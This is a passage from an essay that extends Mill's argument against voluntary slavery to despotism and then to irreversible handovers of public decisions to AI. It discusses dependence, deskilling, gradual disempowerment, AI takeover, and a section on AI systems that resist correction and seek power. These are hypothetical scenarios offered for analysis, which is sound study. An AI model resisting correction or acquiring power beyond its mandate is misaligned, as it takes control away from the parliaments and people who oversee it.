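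His other main reason is that a person's interests are safe only when he can stand up for them himself. He gives the example of British working men, most of whom could not vote. He believed that Parliament sincerely wanted to help them, and sometimes helped them too lavishly. Yet he doubted whether even one leading member of either House thought that strikers might have a case. Mill claimed only that the workers were sometimes as near the truth as their employers, and that nobody in Parliament argued their side properly. A good despot would likewise fail to see when his subjects had a case.

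Both reasons count equally against a despot the people chose and one who inherited his throne or took it by conquest. The slavery argument, by contrast, is about whether others must respect a voluntary choice, so it extends to a nation only if something there corresponds to the seller's choice.

### Sixty votes to forty

Suppose 100 citizens vote 60 to 40 to give an admired ruler all public power for ever. The man who sold himself to pay for a hospital disposed only of his own life, but the 60 have given away the other 40's share in the government along with their own. Mill lets any number of people settle by mutual agreement what concerns only themselves, but here the 40 did not agree. He says in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* that what people call self-government is the government of each person by all the others, not by himself.

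The vote is therefore not self-regarding conduct, and the liberty principle does not protect it. Mill struggled to explain how the law could set aside a bargain that harmed only a man who had agreed to it. He would not have that difficulty here, because the 40 lose their security against misgovernment without their consent.

But lack of consent cannot be the whole objection. The same 60 citizens might pass a tax that the other 40 opposed, and no government could work if every such law were illegitimate. Giving a ruler permanent power does the 40 serious harm because they cannot reverse it later. They can go on arguing against the tax, and if 11 of the 60 change their minds, the new majority of 51 to 49 can repeal it. Once the ruler has permanent power, even 99 of the 100 citizens would have no lawful way to remove him.

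If all 100 had voted in favour, the case would look more like selling oneself, but each citizen would still give up less than a slave does. Each loses one vote in 100 and the protection it helped to give him, but a mild ruler may still let him choose his work, his religion and his wife. In the terms used earlier to compare slavery with marriage, the transfer is total for the people, who lose all control over their common affairs, but need not be total for any one of them.

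### Those who never had a vote

Even a unanimous vote would not stay unanimous for long. Suppose, for simplicity, that a country's adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, everyone dies at 80, and the population stays the same size. Suppose also that voters of every age split 60 to 40.

| Years after the vote | Living adults who voted for the ruler | Living adults who voted against | Living adults who had no vote |
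|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 15 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

After ten years, those who voted for the ruler make up only half of the adults he governs, and after sixty they are all dead. A contract to become a slave ends when the slave dies, if not before, but a nation has no natural lifespan, so a permanent grant of power will eventually bind only people who never agreed to it.

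Mill says a person should be free in his own concerns, but not when he acts for somebody else and treats that person's concerns as his own. He is complaining that fathers treat their children as literally part of themselves. The principle also fits a generation that gives away its grandchildren's government, because it makes the same mistake.

Every generation binds later ones to some extent by borrowing money, cutting down forests and writing constitutions. But most constitutions can be amended. If amendment takes a two-thirds majority, people born later will find it difficult but not impossible. Humboldt's objection to letting the dead direct how their heirs use property applies much more strongly to a grant of power that the heirs can never amend.

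### How the four readings fare

The soft-paternalist reading, when applied to a people, supports only delay. A country could require two votes several years apart, so that a panic or a fit of enthusiasm had time to pass. But this would not stop a calm and well-informed majority from choosing a despot. There is also no obvious tribunal to decide whether a nation is in its right mind, since the judges would be voting citizens themselves.

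The freedom-maximizing reading gives no firm answer. Suppose an intolerant majority leaves each citizen 7 units of freedom in private life and 1 more through a share in public decisions. A tolerant despot might leave each citizen 9 units in private life and none in public, making them freer on balance. Mill, who feared the tyranny of the majority, could not dismiss this possibility. He could reply that the 9 units are insecure and will shrink as the people grow passive, but then his argument would depend mostly on his predictions about despotism.

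In the most defensible form of the self-defeat reading, the objection is to putting oneself under someone else's lasting authority. That describes a nation's submission to a despot very well, but only for the 60 who submitted. The 40 and everyone born later have not used their freedom to end their freedom, because other people ended it for them.

The enforcement reading applies best to a nation. It had two weaknesses in the case of a slave. If he remained content, nobody asked the law to enforce the agreement, so it had nothing to refuse. If he rebelled, the master could remind him that he had agreed. In a nation of any size some people will always object, so the ruler will need force from the first day. He can remind the 60 that they agreed to his rule, but the 40 and the young never did.

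The argument changes in two ways for a people, however. First, every government coerces some unwilling people, so enforcing the bargain against them is wrong only if they also have no lawful way left to change the government. Second, no court stands above both parties to declare the bargain void, because the despot appoints the judges. Refusal to enforce his power would have to come from the officials, soldiers and policemen he orders to use it. The Tsar's officials showed that such refusals can work, though they acted in their own interest rather than the public's. Mill's worry about passivity also matters here, because a people who have stopped caring about public affairs will produce few soldiers willing to disobey.

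### Peoples Mill judged unready

Mill accepted despotism in some societies. In *On Liberty*, he calls it "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided it aims to improve them and succeeds. The liberty principle applies only once people can improve through free discussion, a stage he thought all the nations discussed in the essay had reached long ago. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he says slavery may have helped some very early societies by accustoming people to steady work, though he condemns adopting it anywhere in the modern world. He thought India was still far from ready for representative government, and he had made his career in the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

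This is awkward for anyone who cites Mill against despotism. If absolute rule stunts people's minds and leaves their interests unprotected, it should do so in Bengal as well as in England.

In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), Yvonne Chiu and Robert Taylor defend Mill against the charge of inconsistency. On their reading, he accepts a despot only if the despot is working to end his own rule. This is why Mill opposed both forcing civilization on the Mormons, whom missionaries could try to persuade, and the despotism of husbands, since women too could improve through discussion. They piece together from his books the stages through which a legitimate despot would lead his subjects.

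| What the ruler does | What his subjects are supposed to learn |
|---|---|
| keeps the peace and makes them work | obedience and steady industry |
| governs by general laws and gives peasants secure land at fixed rents | planning, thrift and self-control |
| sides with them against local lords | resistance to tyranny, and interests wider than the village |
| calls their representatives to advise him | how to discuss common affairs |
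| gives up his power | |

The peasant farms are partly Chiu and Taylor's own suggestion. Mill's example of the second stage was Jesuit rule in Paraguay, which they find unpromising because he criticized that kind of system elsewhere. But they show fairly convincingly that Mill had a worked-out theory, not just a crude division between civilized peoples and barbarians.

They are less satisfied with his account of why any despot would do this. They find a hint of an answer in his remarks on rival powers within a state. A king who needs help against his barons may give his subjects rights that they later use against his heirs. A foreign ruler has less reason to care about the people he governs, and Mill says that foreigners "do not feel with the people". In effect, he replies by appealing to duty, calling rulers who do not even aim at their subjects' improvement "selfish usurpers".

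Mill also proposed governing India through a permanent body of trained officials, such as the East India Company. Examiners would select the officials, whose only duty would be to the governed. He thought the British public could not govern India well because it knew little about the country and listened mainly to British settlers, many of whom regarded the inhabitants as "mere dirt under their feet". He admitted that his proposal was only "a choice of imperfections". Chiu and Taylor object that examinations select for intelligence, and that Mill gives no reason to expect clever officials to be disinterested.

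The record in India did little to reassure Mill. As Chiu and Taylor recount, British administrators in Bengal mistook the hereditary rent collectors for landowners and made them a landed aristocracy, which ruined itself and did nothing for the land. Mill blamed the administrators' inability to imagine a society unlike their own. As late as 1871, he reported only that the government had resolved to give peasants in the northern provinces permanent tenure at fixed rents. By the table's standard, British rule had still not completed the second stage even there.

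Other scholars think that the theory excused the empire. Chiu and Taylor report Uday Mehta's charge that Mill put progress above consent and so overlooked how exploitative colonial rule was. They also report Jennifer Pitts's charge that he avoided asking whether such rule was inherently prone to abuse. In *J. S. Mill's Political Thought* (2007), a collection edited by Urbinati and Zakaras, Nadia Urbinati partly defends Mill. She argues that he denied that a country with representative government could legitimately conquer colonies, and that he wanted to keep its existing colonies out of its politicians' control. In the same collection, Karuna Mantena argues that liberals who thought like Mill, when disappointed by reforms in the colonies, easily slid into claiming that the subject peoples were racially inferior. She thinks Mill avoided this but others under his influence did not.

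Chiu and Taylor are probably right that Mill's position is consistent, but this does not answer the objection about empire. His test is whether a people is ready to govern itself, and in practice the ruler decides that. Officials who sincerely believe the theory can go on finding their subjects unready for a century, especially if their own careers depend on it. Mill saw this danger in the case of British workers, whose interests he would not leave to a well-meaning Parliament. The kind of temporary dictator Mill accepted at least receives his power from the people he rules, for a period fixed in advance, whereas the people of India had not chosen their rulers or set a date for them to leave.

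## Decisions handed to AI systems: what would make it irreversible?

Handing a society's decisions to AI systems is irreversible if the society cannot afterwards take them back, in law or in fact. This could happen without anybody voting for it. Mill described the Tsar as free to dismiss his officials but unable to govern without them, and a government that relied on AI systems could end up in the same position.

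### A budget in four stages

Suppose a state spends 100 billion a year. Each autumn its parliament decides how much goes to pensions, hospitals, schools and so on, and 100 finance ministry officials draft the budget. The state might hand this work to an AI system in four stages.

| Stage | What the AI system does | What parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | drafts a budget | amend the draft, reject it or ask the officials for another |
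| Delegation | decides the spending and makes the payments | overrule any decision, or replace the system |
| Dependence | decides the spending and makes the payments | vote to overrule the system, though nobody can carry out the vote |
| Surrender | decides the spending and makes the payments | nothing |

Under dependence, the constitution still gives parliament final authority. But the officials have retired, nobody has read the rules that govern the payments, and switching the system off would stop every pension within a month. Parliament is like the wife in the remote settlement, who was legally free to leave but could no longer support herself. Under surrender, either parliament has also lost its legal power, or the system keeps running whatever parliament orders.

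A state could become dependent on AI without delegating anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover. It describes politicians who still make the decisions in name, while AI systems tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A parliament that approved an AI system's draft budget unchanged every year for twenty years would officially only have taken advice. But if nobody else could write a budget by then, it would be as dependent as a parliament that had delegated the job.

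### Authority and the off switch

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes delegation from surrender by whether anyone retains authority. An AI agent is a delegate if it acts under a mandate, which is a record of what somebody has authorized it to do and can revoke. If nobody holds such a mandate, the agent is autonomous, even if people gave it its goals, because "transfer without retained authority dissolves delegation." A parliament that permanently gave up its power to overrule the budget system would therefore no longer be delegating the budget. The paper is a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. It was written mainly with personal assistants in mind, but the distinction applies equally well to a state.

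Ferreira also distinguishes authority over a system from the power to switch it off. Revoking the mandate ends the system's right to act for someone, while shutting it down ends its operation, and different people may hold these two powers. Suppose a minister can switch the system off but cannot make it move 1 billion from roads to schools. She can choose only between the system's budget and no budget. If pensions stop without a budget, she will hardly ever switch the system off.

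Ferreira's definition depends on whether someone retains authority, not on how hard that authority would be to use, so by this definition dependence still counts as delegation. But Ferreira also wants controls outside the agent that the agent cannot bypass, including a mechanism for revoking the mandate. A vote to revoke it would hardly meet that requirement if nobody could carry it out.

People who hand decisions to an AI system can lose their influence even if they remain comfortable. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales calls the loss of the capacity to build a good life "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization "disenfranchisement". An AI system that controlled a public budget and spent it wisely would incapacitate nobody, and hospitals might run better than before, but citizens would still have lost their say over the budget.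 Bales is discussing AI systems that seize power from humanity as a whole, but a parliament could cause a smaller disenfranchisement by voting to hand over decisions.

### Laws that nobody can undo

If an ordinary statute gives an AI system control of the budget, the next parliament can repeal the statute. To bind its successors, a parliament could put the transfer in the constitution and forbid amending that clause. Even this would not make the transfer irreversible on its own, because a later parliament could ignore the clause as long as officials followed parliament's instructions and the police did not stop them.

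Kulveit and colleagues point out that every government so far has needed officials, soldiers and policemen, who can disobey orders. A government that treats them or their families too badly may fall. If AI systems did their work, a government would no longer have to worry about their disobedience. It could also watch people more closely and stop protests before they started. A law that claims to be permanent is therefore much more dangerous when its enforcement no longer depends on people.

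Laws can also become hard to reverse because nobody understands them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that legislation may become too complex for people to deal with unaided if AI systems draft and interpret it. Suppose the budget law has 40,000 clauses that refer to one another. Parliament could repeal any clause, but it would have to ask the AI system which payments would stop.

### Living on the proceeds

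The central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. People have influence through voting and, less visibly, because states rely on them for taxes, work and military service, and firms rely on them as workers and customers. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which need less from their citizens and can give them less attention.

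Suppose a state raises 100 billion in revenue, with 80 billion from taxes on people's earnings and spending and 20 billion from taxes on AI companies. Thirty years later, the two figures have swapped. Giving up AI would once have cost the state up to a fifth of its revenue, but would now cost up to four fifths. A general strike that once put 80 billion at risk now puts only 20 billion at risk. The state therefore has more to lose by giving up AI, and people have less power to make it do so.

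The government could share out the AI companies' profits by paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem, because citizens would then rely on income from a state that no longer needed their taxes. This may be too pessimistic, since pensioners already live largely on state payments and politicians court their votes. But pensioners vote alongside millions of people whose work the state still needs, and nobody knows how much influence they would keep if the state didn't need anyone's work.

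### When nobody can do the work

Suppose the finance ministry has 100 budget officials, stops hiring more once the AI system takes over, and loses 8 per cent of those who remain each year. It has 43 left after ten years, 29 after fifteen and 19 after twenty. If it takes 30 people to write a budget, the ministry loses the ability to write one during the fifteenth year, although nobody makes a decision about it that year. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline may start before the AI system is good enough to do the job, because students have less reason to learn a skill they expect machines to take over, and employers have less reason to teach it.

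People who already have a skill might also lose it by relying on AI, but there is little direct evidence about this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested it directly.

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish clinics. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors took part, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

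Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without the tool (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. On days when the doctors had the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also lower than before the tool arrived, though the difference could be due to chance.

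Something other than the tool may have caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

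A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
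|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone.

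If that is right, doctors may become less attentive while they are used to having help, but they can recover. The finance ministry's problem is different because its future officials would never have learned the work. Neither study tests that situation, since all the doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand.

Even a ministry with no officials left could train new ones while the AI system kept running. But if training took five years, the ministry would have to pay trainees all that time to write budgets that nobody used. There would probably be an election before they finished, and some party would propose ending the training to save money.

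### Nobody wants to withdraw first

Competition can keep a state from taking decisions back from AI systems even when it still has people who could make them. Suppose ten neighbouring states all use AI systems to set their budgets. If one of them goes back to human officials, it loses 5 billion a year, because businesses move to countries that make decisions faster. If all ten go back together, each loses 1 billion a year. The citizens of each state would be willing to pay up to 3 billion a year to control their own budget again. No state will go back alone, because it would be 2 billion a year worse off, even though each would be 2 billion a year better off if all ten went back together.

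Kulveit and colleagues expect both companies and states to face this kind of pressure. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a military rival. Rivals can escape this pressure by agreeing to withdraw together, but each must be able to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

Companies say little in public about this pressure. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of 24 risks from AI. In a related survey, 272 experts had ranked competitive dynamics, meaning a race to build and use AI at the expense of safety, among the risks likely to do the most severe harm. Almost no company mentioned it, though companies may worry about a risk without saying so publicly. Meanwhile, the share of American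 companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August, but those figures don't show how many let AI make decisions.

### Systems that resist correction

A state could become dependent even on an AI system that did exactly what people told it to do. If the system resisted correction, the state could lose control of the decisions it had delegated without first becoming dependent. The usual reason for expecting such resistance, as Bales sets out, is that money, technology and other forms of power are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal may try to acquire them. A budget system with the goal of reducing the national debt, for example, could do so more easily if parliament could not raise spending. Bales considers the argument worth taking seriously but far from decisive, and guesses that AI systems will not seek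 power without limit.

Ferreira argues that an agent that may be faulty or compromised cannot be the only authority over its own limits, so people outside the system have to control what it may do, and it must not be able to change its basic constraints through learning. For the budget, the system might need a code from a parliamentary clerk for any payment over 10 million. This is a sensible safeguard under delegation, but it protects much less under dependence, because a clerk who cannot tell a good payment from a bad one will approve them all.

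### Would people let it happen?

People could disobey a permanent law, put up with a lower income, retrain officials or make an agreement with rival states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies may fail because a loss of influence in one part of society causes losses elsewhere. For example, AI companies that had grown rich from running public services could pay for campaigns against retraining officials, and AI systems might write most of the news that voters read about the issue. This could happen without any AI system planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible and might end in human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

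Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account, in which each change strengthens the next, leaves out organized resistance. He thinks this is unlike the history of technology, in which people have fought over inventions and changed how societies used them. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks the process could divide, reverse or suddenly change direction.

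Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and act together to stop it. But they answer mostly by describing further pressures in the same direction, so Jedlička's objection is largely fair. It is strongest in the early stages. While people's work and spending still bring in 80 of the state's 100 billion, a strike can change policy, but it will achieve much less once they bring in 20. People would therefore have to resist while the AI system was working well and parliament could still overrule it, which is when they would see the least need to. Mill worried about a good despot for a similar reason.

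### The argument of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI and whether they should willingly step aside for it, according to the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) said Axios had reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions.

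Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. It also reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

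The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude, addresses irrevocability more directly. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people come to trust them. But it considers giving them irrevocable power over high-stakes matters a much bigger step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible.

These statements clearly oppose surrendering control to AI, but they are less clear about depending on it, since a parliament that could no longer write a budget without AI might still be democratic and keep all its legal powers. Castro distinguishes letting machines govern people from letting them do more of people's work, and observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to keep the two apart.

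Anthropic's own work shows why. The company said that Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September, and that this was speeding up the development of the next model. Scientific American reports studies in which relying on AI tools weakened the abilities of software engineers and doctors. If Anthropic's engineers could no longer write or check the code themselves, they would depend on Claude much as the parliament depends on its budget system, even though nobody had asked Claude to govern anything.

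## What each reading says about an irreversible handover to AI

Several writers compare a society that can no longer manage without AI to a man who sells himself into slavery, even though the society has signed no contract. Some argue for the comparison, while others mostly assert it.

### Happy slaves and enslaved masters

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI system that is far more intelligent than people and really does act in their interests. It offers to decide what they eat, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote. Their lives will go better if they accept than if they keep making their own, worse decisions. Krook expects them to accept and become "happy slaves". He also compares them to people under a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers someone's power to run her own life to a guardian. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled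 her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021.

Krook's case against this future rests on his assumption that no reward can make up for losing autonomy. He supports it with the slaves of the American South, whose owners insisted that they were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But Douglass was denying that the slaves were happy, which doesn't show that real happiness couldn't make up for losing autonomy. The slaves also had not chosen their condition, unlike the person in Mill's passage on selling oneself into slavery. Krook does not discuss that passage, though he quotes Mill's remark that human nature is like a tree, which has to grow by its own inward forces.

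Green's essay *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, written for Santa Clara University's ethics centre, begins with the loss of skills. When one person delegates a job to another, somebody still knows how to do it. If only AI can do the job, people can choose their goals but cannot reach them without its help. Green borrows from Alexandre Kojève, an interpreter of Hegel, the idea that a master who cannot do the work himself is in effect enslaved to the slave who does it. He calls people who depend on AI "enslaved masters".

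That is a fairly good description of a parliament that depends on AI. It can vote to give schools another billion, but only the AI system can move the money. Kojève's master, however, still gives the orders even though he is helpless without his slave, so the comparison does not cover AI directing people. Green partly fills this gap by adding that AI can also shape what people want, through surveillance, recommendations and addiction.

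Green also says that people are not choosing this future voluntarily "in the sense of informed consent". He argues that if we see someone selling himself into slavery, perhaps without realizing it, we owe it to him to stop him. This is the soft-paternalist argument, but Green doesn't show that people are uninformed, or say what we owe to someone who knows what he is doing.

The most developed argument is in Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He relies on Philip Pettit, who revived the older idea of freedom that Lovett wanted Mill to adopt. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A kind superintelligent AI could interfere with everyone in this way, so people would be like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow considers the objection that such an AI would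 act only in our interests, and answers that people under another's power are free only if they can contest that power and, in the end, resist it.

By Sparrow's argument, people ruled by a superintelligence would be slaves whether they had voted for its rule, drifted into it or lost a war against the AI. This is a good argument that such rule resembles slavery, but it does little to address Mill's problem, which is what to do when people choose such a condition. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets.

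### Did the public choose it?

Suppose parliament is considering a law that would give an AI system permanent control of the budget. The constitution might forbid the law, so that judges could strike it down. Parliament might instead be free to pass the law, but nobody would treat it as binding, so a later parliament could undo it. Or voters might only have good reasons to oppose the law, which they could ignore. Mill took the second approach to the slavery contract, which he thought should not be binding.

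A soft paternalist would ask whether voters understood the law and were free to reject it. If they were, he would let them surrender the budget permanently. But there is some reason to doubt how free they would be. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI. He said that people in the AI industry largely expect machines to take over running society because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they agree that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who says that he does not prefer permanent rule by AI but cannot see any other outcome.

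When someone agrees to something because he thinks it is inevitable, we learn little about what he wants. Suppose 70 voters in 100 would rather keep control of the budget, but 40 of them think resistance is pointless and vote for the law that hands it over. The law passes by 70 votes to 30 and looks much more popular than it is. If resistance could have worked, the 40 were misinformed, and their votes helped bring about the outcome they predicted.

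Feinberg's presumption would make a soft paternalist much stricter. If a wrongful surrender is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the constitution should forbid surrender whenever the chance that the public's choice is defective exceeds about 1 per cent, and nobody could be 99 per cent sure that an electorate's choice was sound. But the weighting was plausible for slavery because someone refused permission to become a slave lost very little, whereas a society that turned down a very good AI system might lose a great deal.

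Dependence is harder for the soft paternalist because there may be no choice to examine. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that key decisions "could be transferred from humans to machines", which suggests that someone transfers them. But a finance ministry that stops hiring budget officials becomes dependent on AI without anyone deciding that it should. The soft paternalist could ask for a warning. For example, the law could require parliament to vote on whether to let the ministry's staff fall below the number needed to write a budget.

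Even that vote might come too late for anyone to understand what they were giving up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If he is right, the public will understand the decision less with each year it waits to see how well AI governs.

### A bet on how the system behaves

On the freedom-maximizing reading, whether the handover is acceptable depends on what the AI system will do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each citizen has 10 units of freedom a year and would have 11 under the system, because better schools and hospitals would give him more options than his share in public decisions did. But each year there is a small chance that the system goes wrong, after which each citizen has 3 units a year and nobody can fix it.

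| Arrangement | Yearly chance of going wrong | Expected freedom over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| no handover | | 600 |
| surrender | 0.2% | 632 |
| surrender | 0.4% | 606 |
| surrender | 1% | 539 |
| delegation, with repairs within a year | 1% | 655 |

Surrender is worthwhile at a yearly risk of four in a thousand but not at ten in a thousand, and nobody can forecast an AI system's behaviour over sixty years precisely enough to tell these risks apart. At the lower risks, this reading would support surrender, perhaps even if the public had voted against it, for the same reason that it seemed to support forcing the labourer to emigrate.

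The last row matters most. When parliament can repair or replace the system, each citizen loses 8 units of freedom, rather than decades of it, if the system fails. Someone who wants people to have as much freedom as possible should therefore prefer a revocable delegation to a surrender, unless permanence itself brings a large benefit.

The count may also miss what AI is most likely to take away. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticizes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for "Choice Engines", AI systems that correct people's biases and steer them towards what they would choose if they were thinking clearly. Users keep every option because they can always ignore the advice. But someone who follows it for ten years gets more of what she wants while the system increasingly decides what counts as good for her, and she may lose the judgment she would need to disagree.

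The essay cites an experiment on high-school students, who scored 48 per cent higher on practice work when they used ChatGPT but 17 per cent lower on exams without it. Unlike the doctors in the colonoscopy studies, these students were still learning. The experiment tested schoolwork, not values, but it suggests AI can improve people's results while they learn less. A citizen could lose her judgment in the same way while keeping every unit counted in the table.

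### A vote to stop voting

The purposive form of the self-defeat reading supports the most direct objection to an irreversible handover. If the reason to respect a nation's decisions is that doing so lets it go on governing itself, that reason doesn't apply to a decision that ends its self-government. The clearest example is a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by Teslo, that would leave later voters with nothing to decide. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, they could just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

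Most surrenders would be smaller. If a city permanently let an AI system time its traffic lights, nobody would say it had stopped governing itself. A nation that surrendered control of its budget could still write its criminal law, though it could not pay for new prisons or close old ones to save money. Mill gives no test for how much a nation must give up before it stops governing itself. Self-government could also end gradually. If a state surrendered one of its twenty departments each year, it would govern none of them after twenty years, even though no single vote had ended its self-government.

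A surrender might also leave no one new in charge. Suppose the system only applies, forever, the spending rules that voters approved in 2030. Those voters are a little like the sedated patient whose doctors follow her instructions, since the system does only what they asked. The comparison doesn't fit their grandchildren, who have to live under rules made by people who are dead. The objection is therefore stronger for people who had no vote, although they never used their own freedom to give it up.

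Where the objection applies, it supports refusing to treat the vote as binding. Forbidding the vote would require a further reason, as with the slavery contract. If the handover happens through dependence, nobody may have voted to give up anything, so there is no decision to disregard. The purpose behind the objection still gives voters a reason to keep enough officials to write a budget.

### No court to refuse

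Suppose parliament signs a ninety-nine-year contract with the company that runs the budget system, and after ten years the voters want control of their budget back. On the enforcement reading, a court should not hold the state to the contract, though it might order compensation. Krook's example helps show why this matters. Spears could eventually ask a judge to end her conservatorship, and it ended that same year.

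The reading assumes that the master needs somebody's help. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie, who made the phrase "voluntary servitude" famous, argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him and falls when they stop serving him. Ménissier (2021), in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, uses this idea to describe what may weaken political freedom in a society organized around algorithms. The idea fits dependence well, because people can gradually come to serve without a contract. But refusing to serve works only while the ruler needs people to obey. If the budget system makes the payments itself and controls the machines that guard it, a judge's ruling that the contract is void will change nothing.

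If the handover is irreversible because parliament has come to depend on the AI, the courts have little to refuse to enforce, since parliament already has the legal right to take the budget back. Parliament lacks people who could write a budget, and a court cannot provide them.

The reading therefore protects a people only while someone must act before the system's decisions take effect. It suggests keeping such a person in place as a precaution. If a treasury official had to release the money each month, parliament could order her to stop. That power would be real under delegation, but under dependence it would be no more useful than the minister's off switch.

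### The verdicts compared

| Reading | Forbids a handover? | Refuses to treat it as binding? | Advises against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-paternalist | only while the public is uninformed or under pressure | only if the public was uninformed or under pressure when it agreed | not if the public is informed and free to refuse |
| Freedom-maximizing | only if it would clearly cost people freedom | only if it turns out to cost them freedom | depends on the forecast, but usually prefers delegation |
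| Self-defeat (purposive form) | no, without a further reason | yes, if it ends collective self-direction | yes, on the same condition |
| Enforcement | no | yes, once the people want to withdraw | only against systems that need nobody's help |

No reading supports forbidding an irreversible handover in every case. There is stronger support for refusing to treat one as binding, but that refusal matters only when the obstacle to reversing it is a law or a contract. It can free a parliament from a clause that claims to be permanent, but it can't help one that is already legally free to take back control and no longer knows how to write a budget. Only the advice in the last column is much use against dependence, and people would have to take it before they became dependent.

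### How far the comparison with slavery holds

A slave-owner uses his slaves for his own purposes, but an AI system may have no purposes of its own. Sparrow replies that an AI with the power to harm people would dominate them even if it never wanted to harm them, though he admits that this pushes Pettit's idea of freedom to its limits. He also says it is unclear whether a system that could never want to act against people's interests would be an agent at all. If it were not, it would be hard to call it a master.

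A better reply is to ask whether people control the system. If the company's engineers can change what the system spends money on and parliament cannot, the state has human masters, who certainly have interests. If nobody can change it, the word "slavery" fits less well. But Mill's main complaints about the good despot, that people would stop thinking about public affairs and have no way to defend their interests, would still apply, because neither depends on the ruler wanting anything for himself.

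Another difference is that people might keep their private liberty. A citizen whose state has surrendered its budget to an AI can still change jobs, marry and go climbing, whereas a slave needs permission for all of these. Mill's answer was that people who keep their liberties only as long as someone else allows it are still legally slaves. Such liberties might also shrink. In Krook's example, a self-driving car whose only task is to prevent injuries might refuse to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a wet night. Similarly, a budget system designed to save lives might stop paying for mountain rescue, which would make climbing more dangerous even if no one forbade it.

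This reply is strong against a system that controls most public decisions but weak against one with a narrow task and fixed limits. Even permanently giving up control of a budget affects only part of a person's life, so it is closer to the lasting promises Mill was cautious about than to the sale of oneself into slavery, which he was sure courts should not uphold.

### If AI would govern better

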